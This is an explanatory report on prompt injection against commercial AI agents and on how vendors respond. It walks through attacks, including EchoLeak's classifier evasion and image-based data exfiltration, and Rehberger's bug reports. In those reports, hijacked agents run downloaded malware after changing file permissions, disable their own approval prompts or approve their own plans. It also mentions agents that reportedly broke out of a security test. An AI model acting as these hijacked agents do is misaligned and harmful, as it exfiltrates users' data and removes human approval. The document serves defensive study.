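# Security spending on commercial AI agents, and how demonstrated attacks compare with real breaches

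## How AI agents are hijacked, and what counts as a breach

An AI agent is a product in which a language model uses tools such as a browser, a mailbox, a file system or a payment service to carry out tasks for a user. Agents read a lot of text written by strangers, including web pages, incoming email and shared documents, and they act with the permissions of the person or company using them. Someone who can put text where an agent will read it may therefore be able to make the agent do something its user never asked for.

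This technique is called prompt injection. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) listed 17 cases between April 2023 and June 2025 in which researchers had used it to get private data out of a working product. The list includes Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic. There are far fewer public records of criminals using prompt injection to steal data from victims.

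### What companies sell as agents

The word "agent" has no settled definition. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a 2026 brief from an industry body, gives a working definition of an agent as a system that pursues goals for a user using outside tools. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, distinguishes agents from a bare language model, which takes one input and returns one output. An agent also keeps information from one step to the next, plans a sequence of actions and changes things outside itself.

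Three kinds of agent matter most commercially. A browser agent operates websites. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google released one for Chrome in July 2026 that books travel and fills in forms without supervision. A coding agent works inside a programmer's project. The model in Google's Antigravity, for example, can read the programmer's files and open web pages. An office assistant answers questions from a company's own records. Microsoft 365 Copilot, which is built into Outlook, Word and Teams, does this by searching an employee's mail, files and chats. In 2025 Copilot was one of the more limited agents because it could not send an email on its own, but it could still leak one.

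### Why a model confuses data with instructions

Before an agent takes a step, its software assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, then the user's request, then the output of each tool, such as the text of a web page. The model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C gave an example of the consequence in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV, and the candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. The recruiter meant the CV as data, but the model only predicts the next token from the combined text, with no separation between data and instructions.

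Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers now prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the form's contents to the database as data that can't be executed. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from Perplexity, which sells the Comet browser agent, calls strict separation of code and data the linchpin of web security. Language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query, and David C doubts that they ever will.

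Developers label each passage a model processes with a role (system instructions, user, tool output, or the model's own reasoning) and train models to give tool output no authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the labels work. They wrapped identical passages in different labels and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the role from the model's internal activity. Because only the labels differed, the probe could learn only their effect. They then labelled text written like a user's request as tool output. The probe still gave it a 76 to 88% probability of being user text, and never more than 20% of being tool output.

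So the way a passage is written affects whether a model treats it as user text more than its label does, and an attacker controls the writing. How strongly a planted command registered as user text also predicted whether the attack worked. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command registered least strongly and 70% when it registered most strongly. The probes covered four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and it is still unknown whether the largest commercial models behave the same way.

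Models ignore many injections. Ye and colleagues attribute this mainly to training on known attack patterns, which helps until someone finds a new wording. This is why writers on the subject say that models cannot *reliably* separate instructions from data. The success rate of test attacks varies widely with the model and the attacker's effort.

### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types something meant to override the developer's rules. In indirect prompt injection, the user becomes the victim (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026, *The Promptware Kill Chain*). The attacker plants instructions in a web page, document, email or calendar invitation and waits for someone's agent to fetch it. One poisoned page can reach every user whose agent reads it, with no extra effort from the attacker. Attackers can hide the instructions from people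 by writing them in white text on a white background, in characters that screens do not display, or inside an image.

The company Preamble privately reported the direct form of prompt injection to OpenAI in May 2022, and Willison named it that September. Kai Greshake and five co-authors described the indirect form in February 2023. Willison distinguishes both from jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to say something its developer forbids. A jailbreak mostly embarrasses the developer, and Willison complains that people who confuse it with prompt injection dismiss prompt injection as someone else's problem.

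### EchoLeak, step by step

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is the best-documented indirect injection against an office assistant. Aim Labs, the research arm of the security company Aim Security, built it against Microsoft 365 Copilot and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. The researchers give their own account in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025).

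The attack began with an email from outside the company. Microsoft used a classifier to catch prompt injections in incoming content. To evade it, the researchers wrote their instructions as if for the human recipient and never mentioned an AI, and the classifier let the email through.

The email then stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question. Copilot answers by retrieving passages that resemble the question and adding them to the model's prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The researchers wrote a long email covering many routine office topics so that Copilot would be likely to retrieve part of it whatever the question. EchoLeak is called a "zero-click" attack because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything, though they did have to use Copilot.

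Once retrieved, the attacker's text was in the same prompt as the employee's question and the company's documents. The model followed the attacker's instructions, picking out the most sensitive information in the prompt and writing it into a web address in its answer. A further instruction stopped Copilot from citing the email as a source, so the employee could not tell where the odd answer came from.

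The researchers still had to get the data out of the company. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but its filter recognised only the usual way of writing a link and missed a variant. Because a link needs a click, the researchers used an image, which a browser requests automatically. The stolen data was part of the image's address, so the request carried it out. Microsoft had also restricted which domains could supply images, but the researchers found an approved Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any outside address, and they sent the data through it.

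Microsoft took about five months to fix the flaw. Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, that this was very long and that a first fix in April was incomplete. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, date the final fix to May. Microsoft applied it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and the flaw was made public on 11 June. According to Reddy and Gujral, the changes included stripping the variant links and embedded images from outside content. This blocks the route EchoLeak used to send data out, but it doesn't make the model less likely to follow malicious instructions. Gruss thought a lasting fix would need either ad hoc controls or a new design that separates trusted instructions from untrusted data. Microsoft has since disclosed other flaws through which Copilot could leak information,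 including *CVE-2026-26129* and *CVE-2026-42824*, and says it has fully mitigated both.

Nobody has identified a customer whom EchoLeak harmed. Microsoft told Goldman that its customers were unaffected, and the vulnerability record that GCVE (2025) republishes includes an assessment dated 14 June 2025 that lists exploitation as "none". Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so outsiders mostly have to rely on the company's account. The severity ratings don't show whether anyone was harmed, because they measure what a flaw would allow. Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5. The scores differ largely because Microsoft judged that the damage could spread beyond the flawed component.

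Aim's statements also call for some care because the company sells a product to block such attacks. Ravia wrote that, to the best of Aim's knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented EchoLeak. But Aim Security's *EchoLeak* says on its question-and-answer page that organisations could configure Copilot to ignore external email.

### Three conditions for data theft

Willison's "lethal trifecta" explains why the attack worked. An agent is open to data theft when it has all three of the following:

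- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image an attacker could have written
- a way to send information out

Copilot had access to the employee's files, read outside email, and could trigger a request to an outside server through its answers. Attacks on very different products have used the same combination. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, in which a crafted email made ChatGPT's Deep Research feature search a connected Gmail inbox and send what it found to the attacker's web address. Willison recorded a demonstration against Antigravity in which the security firm PromptArmor hid instructions in tiny type in an online programming guide. The agent collected passwords and code from the programmer's workspace and sent them out through its browser.

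Removing any one condition prevents the attack, and vendors usually remove the agent's ability to send data out because it is the easiest to block. But an email assistant that cannot read mail from strangers, or cannot reply to anyone, is much less useful. Willison adds that a vendor can lock down only its own product, so users who connect several tools to one agent can recreate all the conditions without noticing.

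The three conditions cover only theft. A hijacked agent can also delete files or make a payment, neither of which requires access to secrets. Microsoft (2025) lists both data theft and unintended actions under the user's credentials as possible effects of indirect injection.

### From vulnerability to breach

News reports often use "attack", "exploit" and "breach" interchangeably. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit because it affected a real product, but it had no real victim. This section uses five terms to distinguish such cases.

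| Term | Meaning | Example with an office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | A flaw that would let an attacker hijack an agent or profit from a hijack | A filter misses one way of writing a link |
| Demonstration | A proof-of-concept attack by researchers, with no unwilling victim | Researchers extract data from their own test account |
| Attempt | Malicious content that a real attacker has placed, whether or not any agent obeys it | A criminal emails hidden instructions to a thousand companies |
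| Hijack | A prompt injection that succeeds, so that the agent takes an action the attacker chose | The assistant writes a secret into a web address |
| Breach | An attack by a real attacker that harms an unwilling victim through data, money, access or damage | The secret reaches the criminal's server |

An agent can be hijacked in a test as well as in a crime. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), counts an agent as hijacked once it completes the task the attacker planted, and all of CAISI's tests ran in simulated workplaces. A criminal hijack does not always end in a breach. If a real attacker had used an early version of EchoLeak, before the researchers found the Teams service, Copilot would have followed the instructions but the browser would have blocked the request. Under these definitions, EchoLeak was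 a severe vulnerability and a successful demonstration, with no attempt or breach on record.

### Who can gain or lose

A breach of an office assistant would affect at least five parties, including the model developer, the vendor, the deployer and the user. The model developer trains the model, as OpenAI did for Copilot in 2025. The vendor, which for Copilot is Microsoft, builds and sells the agent, earns the revenue and pays for repairs. In other products, one company fills both roles. The deployer is the organisation that connects the agent to its own mail and files. It saves labour, but its secrets are at risk. The user is the employee who asks the agent questions and may have to explain afterwards where the data went.

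Third parties have the least say. A client whose contract sits in the employee's mailbox never chose Copilot and may not know that the company uses it. The Frontier Model Forum uses the term for the shops and websites that agents deal with, which can also lose money when an agent follows an attacker's orders. The Forum calls agent security a shared responsibility, though each party controls a different part of it. A deployer, for example, can limit what an agent can access but cannot retrain the model.

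Demonstrations have continued since EchoLeak. Willison has filed 45 posts on his weblog under "exfiltration-attacks", and Brodt and colleagues analysed a combined 36 studies and incidents. Observers disagree about why there are so few recorded breaches by comparison. Attackers may seldom try such attacks, may try and fail, or may succeed without anyone noticing or reporting it. These explanations call for very different levels of security spending.

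## The critics' case: agents are sold before they can be secured

Some security researchers are not reassured by the small number of recorded breaches. They argue that vendors are knowingly selling products that are vulnerable to prompt injection, a flaw the vendors cannot remove. OpenAI has said the problem may never be fully solved, yet vendors have given agents access to mail, files and payments. The critics think each month without a disaster makes that decision look better than it is, because the flaw remains.

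Willison has argued this the longest. In September 2022 he wrote that some systems perhaps should not be built until someone finds a robust defence. In *The Summer of Johann* (2025), after reading two weeks of reports about hijacked coding agents, he added, "It looks like we built them anyway!" The security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote on his blog that same month that no agent is secure against these attacks, and that most developers are pretending the problem does not exist. Researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, hijacked Perplexity's Comet in August 2025, and by October were calling indirect prompt injection a systemic problem for all AI browsers.

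The critics need only show that vendors are relying on a clean record that would look much the same whether agents were safe or attackers had not yet tried very hard. Their case does not depend on a disaster being likely in any given year.

### Normalization of deviance

Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, explains the vendors' behaviour as "normalization of deviance", a term from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. After a flight in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded one of the rings, which the design did not allow for. Because the shuttle had returned safely, engineers and managers analysed the damage and decided they could tolerate it, and they did the same after later flights. The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at the booster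 manufacturer advised against flying in such cold weather, but managers overruled them. A joint failed and all seven crew members died.

Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. Few of those involved thought they were breaking a rule, because they had moved the standard a little at a time and each safe return seemed to justify the last move. Rehberger applied the idea to AI in a December 2025 essay. Willison (2025) linked to the essay and asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection without a headline-grabbing case of real economic harm. *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), a conference paper on Rehberger's research, warns of the same drift and adds that current practice shifts responsibility to users. Luu's *Normalization of deviance* describes the pattern in ordinary office life, at a well-liked software company that lost perhaps half its new hires within a year and thought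 this normal.

The comparison fits in one important way. An agent that got through a year without a known breach still can't separate data from instructions, just as a shuttle that landed safely with a damaged seal still had a bad joint. Some of the differences strengthen the critics' argument. NASA recovered its boosters after each flight and could inspect the burnt rings, while a vendor may have nothing to inspect after a quiet hijack. The risk from a rocket joint also depended on physical conditions such as temperature, whereas the risk to an agent depends on what criminals find worth their time, which can change quickly.

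The word "deviance" is harder to justify. NASA drifted from a written design standard, whereas agent vendors never agreed on a rule against combining private data with strangers' text. They do have older software security norms, such as not letting a stranger run commands on a customer's computer, and some vendors still enforce these strictly. The analogy therefore has to be checked one vendor at a time. It also can't show how large the danger is, since a long quiet period would also be expected if the danger were small.

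### The August 2025 bug reports

Rehberger published 29 posts on his blog, Embrace the Red, in August 2025, nearly all about ways to attack an agent. His index of the posts, *Wrap Up*, covers ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Devin, Google Jules, Amazon Q Developer, Windsurf, Manus and several others. Most are coding agents, which can run commands and often run where passwords and private code are stored.

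Rehberger paid $500 for a month's access to Cognition's agent, Devin. Embrace the Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection* describes how he asked it to investigate a bug report that mentioned a support tool. Devin followed a link to a page Rehberger controlled, downloaded the program it found there and tried to run it. When the operating system refused permission, Devin changed the file's permissions and ran the program, which gave Rehberger remote control of the machine.

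Other products asked the user for approval, but Rehberger found ways around it. Claude Code required consent for most commands but ran a few harmless-looking ones without asking. Some of these looked up internet addresses, and an attacker could hide stolen data in the lookup. Injected text could make GitHub Copilot edit its own settings to stop asking for approval. Jules proposed a plan and waited for the user, but if the user did nothing, it approved the plan itself, at first after 30 seconds and later after two minutes. Embrace the Red's *Google Jules* describes a test in which the agent sent a file to Rehberger's server before showing any plan.

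The last post presented AgentHopper, a demonstration virus that could spread from one programmer's project to another's by hijacking any of four coding agents. Rehberger added an approval step to keep it within his own test projects.

Vendors responded very differently. Rehberger (2025) gave some of the dates in *Agentic ProbLLMs*, a December talk with the same title as the later paper. The rest are in the blog posts.

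| Product | Reported | What the vendor did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 26 May 2025 | Anthropic rated the flaw high severity and fixed it by 6 June |
| Amazon Q Developer | 5 July 2025 | Amazon fixed it on 17 July and issued an advisory on 7 October |
| Google Jules | 21 May 2025 | Google took Jules out of beta by August, with the weaknesses only partly mitigated as far as Rehberger could tell |
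| Windsurf | 30 May 2025 | Windsurf acknowledged the report, ignored further questions for three months, then promised fixes without a date |
| Devin | 6 April 2025 | Cognition acknowledged the report, then left follow-up questions unanswered for more than 120 days |

Microsoft fixed the Copilot flaw on 12 August, after reports from Rehberger and two other researchers. So two large vendors repaired serious flaws in under two weeks, and a third did so in its regular monthly update. The industry still seems to care about security. Rehberger wrote on the home page of the series, Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), that vendors had fixed many of the flaws and that he was exposing unresponsive vendors to press them to act. He chose which products to test and which results to publish, so we can't infer from the series what share of all agents had such flaws.

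Willison thought vendors had mostly left flaws unfixed when a fix would make the tool much less useful. A coding agent that can't visit unfamiliar websites, for example, can't look up documentation. This explains only some of the cases. Google's Jules and Windsurf both leaked data by loading images from an attacker's server, much as Copilot did in EchoLeak, and blocking those images would not have made either tool much less useful. Rehberger said the flaw was quite easy to fix, and Microsoft had already fixed a similar one in GitHub Copilot the year before.

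A more ordinary explanation for Windsurf's silence is that the company had recently lost its chief executive and core members of its team, as Embrace the Red's *Hijacking Windsurf* mentions. HiddenLayer (2025), a security company, also got no reply. It emailed Windsurf about a similar leak on 1 August, followed up two weeks later and published on 17 October. That leak worked even with automatic execution turned off.

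### Reports that vendors declined to act on

A vendor's decision that a reported problem isn't its to fix is more revealing than a slow repair, which may only mean that the company is busy. In October 2024, Rehberger used a web page to make Anthropic's Computer Use, an early agent that operates a desktop, download and run malware. Anthropic closed his report as "informative" because its disclaimer already warned of the risk. Rehberger concluded that customers and developers were on their own.

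Google has taken a similar position on invisible text. Gemini models may follow instructions written in Unicode characters that do not appear on screen. Researchers first reported this to Google in February 2024, and Rehberger said in December 2025 that Google had still not dealt with it in the model. According to TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue*, Google regards the technique as social engineering, which means deceiving a person, rather than a security flaw. That description is odd because the person can't see the text. Applications can also fix the problem easily. Embrace the Red's *Sneaking Invisible Instructions by Developers in Windsurf* reports that Amp and Amazon Q Developer deal with it in the application and that many other apps delete the characters.

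Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, placed responsibility for a reported flaw on its customers. The security company Mindgard spent seven months trying to get Cursor to act on the flaw, according to Mindgard's *Cursor 0day*. Cursor's security chief eventually explained that an automation failure had kept the report out of the usual process. The company later said the flaw fell outside both its bug bounty and its definition of a security issue, because customers must judge for themselves whether the code they open is safe. Mindgard disputes this in *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?*, though it sells AI security and benefits from the attention. Even vendors that accept a report may not tell their users about it. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that the three companies paid researchers for agent hijacks but kept quiet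 about the flaws.

These refusals are the best evidence for the normalization argument, since in each one a company looked at a known way to misuse its product and classed it as acceptable. They don't establish whether the company refused because it was in a hurry, thought the risk was low, or drew the boundary of its responsibility in a convenient place.

### The launch of ChatGPT Atlas

OpenAI released Atlas, a browser with ChatGPT built in, on 21 October 2025. Its agent mode could click and type on websites where the user had already logged in. The next day OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote publicly that prompt injection remained an unsolved security problem and that attackers would put considerable resources into exploiting it. OpenAI therefore knew about the flaw when it launched Atlas. It had restricted the agent, which couldn't download files or run code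 in the browser and paused on sensitive sites such as banks. Users could also run the agent logged out.

Within days, the security firm NeuralTrust showed that Atlas could mistake a malformed web address pasted into its address bar for a command from the user. Researchers at the University of Washington later used one website to steal information from another embedded in it. They found conditions that could allow similar attacks in Gemini in Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet. David Kohlbrenner, who helped lead the work, concluded that "Browser agents aren't ready for the public." His team also found that browsers were generally safer when they gave their agents fewer permissions, so vendors can reduce the danger even if they can't stop a model from following planted text.

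The attacks continued the following summer, when the security company Zenity hijacked Atlas, Comet, Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome and Copilot in Edge at the 2026 Black Hat security conference. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* reports that an email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post was enough, without the victim clicking on anything. A link made Atlas send phishing messages from the victim's WhatsApp account, according to CTech. Zenity also got Atlas to prepare an Amazon order for delivery to an attacker's address, and used a second AI assistant to complete it. On Comet, a calendar invitation let Zenity take over a password manager account.

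Although these are all demonstrations, they show that ten months of work after the launch had not closed the route Stuckey warned about. They don't measure how much harder the attacks had become in that time.

### The July 2026 findings

Four research teams published attacks on agents within about ten days in July 2026. The attacks involved a browser assistant, an agent's stored memory, a cheap backdoor, and changes in the connectors that link an agent to outside services. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes them as four versions of one problem. Memory attacks matter because their effects can last. *Hidden prompts can secretly rewrite an AI's memory* (Pal, 2026) describes GhostWriter, which plants false memories that influence what the agent later tells its user and does on its own.

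The browser attack is the most useful for judging vendors because its history is public. Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that lets Anthropic's model operate websites. In April 2026 the security firm LayerX found that another extension with no special permissions could send it any instruction. Anthropic responded in May by limiting outside requests to nine fixed tasks. Three of those tasks read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar.

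The security firm Manifold then found a way to start those tasks, and The Hacker News (2026) confirmed the finding by unpacking the extension. The extension starts a task when the user clicks a certain button on Anthropic's website. Browsers mark whether a click came from a person or a script, but the extension did not check this, so any other extension that could run a script on the site could forge the click.

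By default, Claude asks before acting, so the user would see an approval box for a task they had not started. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 in this mode, and 9.6 if the user had switched on "Act without asking", which let the task run silently. The attacker first had to get a malicious extension into the victim's browser, and could choose only from Anthropic's nine tasks.

Manifold reported the forged click on 21 May, along with a second weakness that outsiders could not yet exploit. Anthropic acknowledged the reports the next day and closed both reports. It said the forged click was part of the problem LayerX had found, which "remains open pending a complete fix". By 9 June Anthropic had marked LayerX's report as resolved, but the code was unchanged on 7 July, eight releases after the version Manifold had tested, and there was still no patch a week later. Manifold proposed a one-line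 fix that would reject forged clicks.

The critics' usual example is planted instructions, and nobody knows how to make a model ignore all of them. This flaw was easier to fix, because any web programmer can check whether a click is real with one line of code. The critics' claim that vendors ship a flaw they *cannot* remove therefore does not explain the delay, which is better evidence of how Anthropic prioritized the fix. The company may have thought the approval box was enough protection, or it may have wanted to replace the whole mechanism rather than patch part of it, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell which.

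Anthropic took the extension out of beta in late August and offered it to all paying customers. GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026) describes built-in defences against prompt injection. The timing alone doesn't prove that the flaw was still there at release, since six weeks had passed and the repair was short. But the wider problem of extensions controlling agents continued. In September, The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) reported an attack on the AI features of five products, including Claude.

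In November, Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* described a more serious version involving Claude Dispatch, which let people send work from a phone or browser to an agent on their computer. A malicious extension could use Dispatch to run code on that computer or another signed in to the same account. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman, whose company sells protection against such extensions, points out that other Claude features still let a web page direct an agent on the user's machine.

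### Dots and Muse

Vendors are now giving agents wider access and selling them to people who are not programmers. OpenAI launched Dots, its personal agents, for its more expensive plans in September 2026, and on 2 December opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026) reported that Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through any accounts the user connects, and can do so without waiting for a request. CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (October 2026) quoted Mark Zuckerberg as saying that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Muse, Meta's rival agent, in a month and a half.

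A Dot connected to a mailbox meets all three of Willison's conditions for data theft, and it can also spend money. EchoLeak worked only once an employee asked Copilot a question, but an agent that acts without being prompted might read a hostile email with nobody present. This is an inference from what the product can do, and OpenAI may have limited those abilities in ways that would stop such an attack. Fast adoption of Dots and Muse doesn't show how well they resist one.

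### How much is known about release pressure

Critics usually attribute all this to commercial haste, and the public record directly supports parts of that explanation. Stuckey's statement shows that OpenAI released Atlas knowing that prompt injection was unsolved. The Jules timer shows that Google chose a default that treated no response as approval. The dates of reports and releases show that vendors kept shipping new versions while known flaws remained unfixed. None of this evidence shows that a manager considered delaying a launch to fix a flaw and decided against it.

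The closest thing to such evidence is mixed. The Information reported in January 2025 that worry about prompt injection was one reason OpenAI had been slow to release its first agent for operating a computer. Anthropic had already released one with a warning attached, and the report said this release surprised OpenAI staff. OpenAI released its own agent later that month.

Later complaints from staff and officials are broader. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging inadequate safeguards, after agents broke out of a security test and attacked another company. The allegation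 is unproven, and no outsider had hijacked those agents through a product on sale. Neither case shows how OpenAI decides when an agent is safe enough from prompt injection.

OpenAI's supporters can point to a costly decision as evidence that the company does not always put the launch date first. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, said that the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI has since said that stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

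But those tests are only partly relevant to hijacking. The two problems overlap, because a model that strays beyond its authorised tasks may also be easier for an outsider to manipulate. Even so, a well-behaved model can still be fooled into following a planted instruction as if the user had written it. OpenAI also held back a model, not an agent. It launched Dots the same month, and a successor model, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed in November.

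## The vendors' case: the risk can be managed after release

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft do not expect to stop every prompt injection, so they agree with their critics on the main technical point. In November 2025, Anthropic wrote that no browser agent was immune and that the risk was meaningful even if only 1% of attacks succeeded. The vendors think they can sell agents anyway, because people already live with a similar risk.

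Vendors usually compare prompt injection to fraud. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* calls it a form of social engineering. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) likens it to online scams and says the company aims to make attacks steadily harder and more expensive. Anthropic compared it to phishing emails when announcing its Chrome extension in August 2025. Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, quoted that passage and credited Anthropic with spending most of the announcement on the risks. Two days earlier, he had written that he expected the whole idea of such an extension to be "fatally flawed".

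The vendors also argue that defences improve as people use agents, and that holding agents back means losing their benefits. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, a year earlier the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services. That access is now routine, and Anthropic says its developers get more done. As agents take on more work, companies lose more by not using them, so Anthropic concentrates on limiting the "blast radius", the most damage a failure could do. By the same reasoning, Anthropic did not ship Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, because it judged the model's blast radius too high.

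### How OpenAI hardened Atlas

Two months after launching Atlas, OpenAI replaced the model in its browser agent because its own testing had found a new class of prompt injections that worked. OpenAI ran the tests with another language model, which it had trained through reinforcement learning to attack the agent. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. This method suits the search for serious attacks, such as making an agent send money, because these can take many steps and the attacker learns only at the end whether they worked.

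Before settling on an attack, OpenAI's attacker could draft an injection and send it to a simulator, which predicted how the agent would respond. The simulator returned a full record of the agent's actions and reasoning, which the attacker used to revise the injection and try again. OpenAI doesn't show that reasoning to outsiders, so a criminal would have less information for refining an attack. The company reports that its attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps. Some of the attacker's strategies had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports.

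In one example OpenAI published, an attacker planted an email in a user's inbox with hidden instructions to send a resignation letter to the chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email, took its instructions as the user's own and sent the resignation instead of writing the reply. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says prompt injection may never be ‘solved’ for browser agents* calls the scenario hypothetical, and it counts as a demonstration in the terms used here.

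OpenAI then trained new versions of the agent against these attacks, concentrating on the ones that still worked, and released the resulting model to all Atlas users. The updated agent detects the planted email and asks the user what to do, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*. Engineers also used the records of successful attacks to improve the monitoring and safety instructions around the model. OpenAI calls this cycle of finding attacks, retraining the model and releasing the update a "rapid response loop". It can also reproduce new techniques it sees criminals using and put them through the same loop internally.

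OpenAI's account gives no attack success rates from before or after the update, so readers can't tell how much harder Atlas became to hijack. Zenity still hijacked it the following August. By then OpenAI was closing Atlas as a separate product and moving its browser agent into the ChatGPT desktop app. OpenAI's James Sun said the app's new features were built on lessons from Atlas users (The Next Web, 2026).

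OpenAI kept using the method after the product ended. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a stronger attacker that OpenAI trained alongside a group of defending models, so that each side had to improve as the other did. OpenAI tested it on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red practised on a simulated copy, then made the real agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that injections hidden in outside content still succeeded more often than those typed into the chat.

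### Google's layers of defence

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes several defences that protect Gemini in Workspace, Google's office suite, at different stages of an attack. For example, a stranger might send an email telling Gemini to find a confidential file and write its contents into a web address.

The first defence is a set of content classifiers that run before Gemini answers. Google trained these separate models to recognise malicious instructions in emails and files, partly using attacks that outside researchers had reported. Gemini leaves out any malicious material and answers from the rest, or gives no answer if all of it is malicious. The classifiers' weak point is that they can miss unfamiliar wording, which is how EchoLeak got past Microsoft's classifier.

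If the email gets through, Google relies on the model to ignore the malicious instructions in it. The company trains Gemini on examples of attacks and surrounds outside content with reminders to stick to the user's task. Both measures are meant to prevent the hijack itself, and both can fail.

The next layer is meant to limit the damage when the earlier defenses fail. Gemini does not load images from outside addresses, and it replaces suspicious links with a notice that it has removed them. Even if Gemini has followed the attacker's instructions, the attacker has no easy way to extract the file's contents. Google says the image rule protects Gemini from EchoLeak's image trick. The rule is stronger than a classifier because it works however the attacker words the email. But Google didn't apply it everywhere, as Rehberger's image leak in Jules showed.

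User confirmation guards against hijacks that make an agent take an action rather than leak data. For example, Gemini lists calendar events and asks the user to approve before deleting them. A user who reads the list can stop the attack at this last step.

Alerts come after Google has blocked something. They tell the user that Gemini found suspicious content and link to a help page, so the user may recognise the next attempt. They can't help someone whose Gemini was hijacked without Google noticing.

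Google updates these layers continuously. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that injection is not a problem you "solve" and move on from. Google keeps a catalogue of attacks from its own testers, outside researchers and public reports, and uses software to generate variations of each. For an urgent threat, it can change a fixed rule, such as which links to remove, faster than it can retrain a model. It then runs simulated attacks on Gmail, Docs and other apps with and without the new defence. Gavish reports that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often, but gives no rates.

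### Planning for hijacks that succeed

Microsoft separates defences that lower the chance of an attack, such as Spotlighting, from those that rule out a particular result, such as blocking a known route for stolen data. Spotlighting marks outside text so that the model can recognise it, for example by putting a special character between all the words. Microsoft said in 2025 that it did not rely on stopping every injection and designed its systems so that one could succeed without harming customers. Its *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* gives developers the same advice and warns that layered defences can slow a product down and sometimes block legitimate actions.

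Some of these limits are hard to keep as agents become more useful. In 2025, Microsoft illustrated user consent with Copilot in Outlook, which could draft an email but left the user to send it. By June 2026, Microsoft (2026) was describing a Copilot that could draft and send email. Copilot may still ask the user first, but Microsoft can no longer cite its inability to send email as a safeguard.

Microsoft has also begun treating injection as a kind of phishing. Its email security service now quarantines messages that contain injections, under the label "high-confidence phishing", according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026). The protection is on by default, but only for customers on the service's higher tier.

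*Claude in Chrome is generally available* says Anthropic tested its Chrome extension with a small group while strengthening its defences, before releasing it widely. The company trains Claude on a growing library of attacks, some found by monitoring real use. Probes scan web content for injections and warn Claude about any they find. A classifier then compares each action with the user's request and blocks those that do not match. Anthropic reports that the combined defences stopped nearly every attack in its latest tests, but it still calls injection a "moving target".

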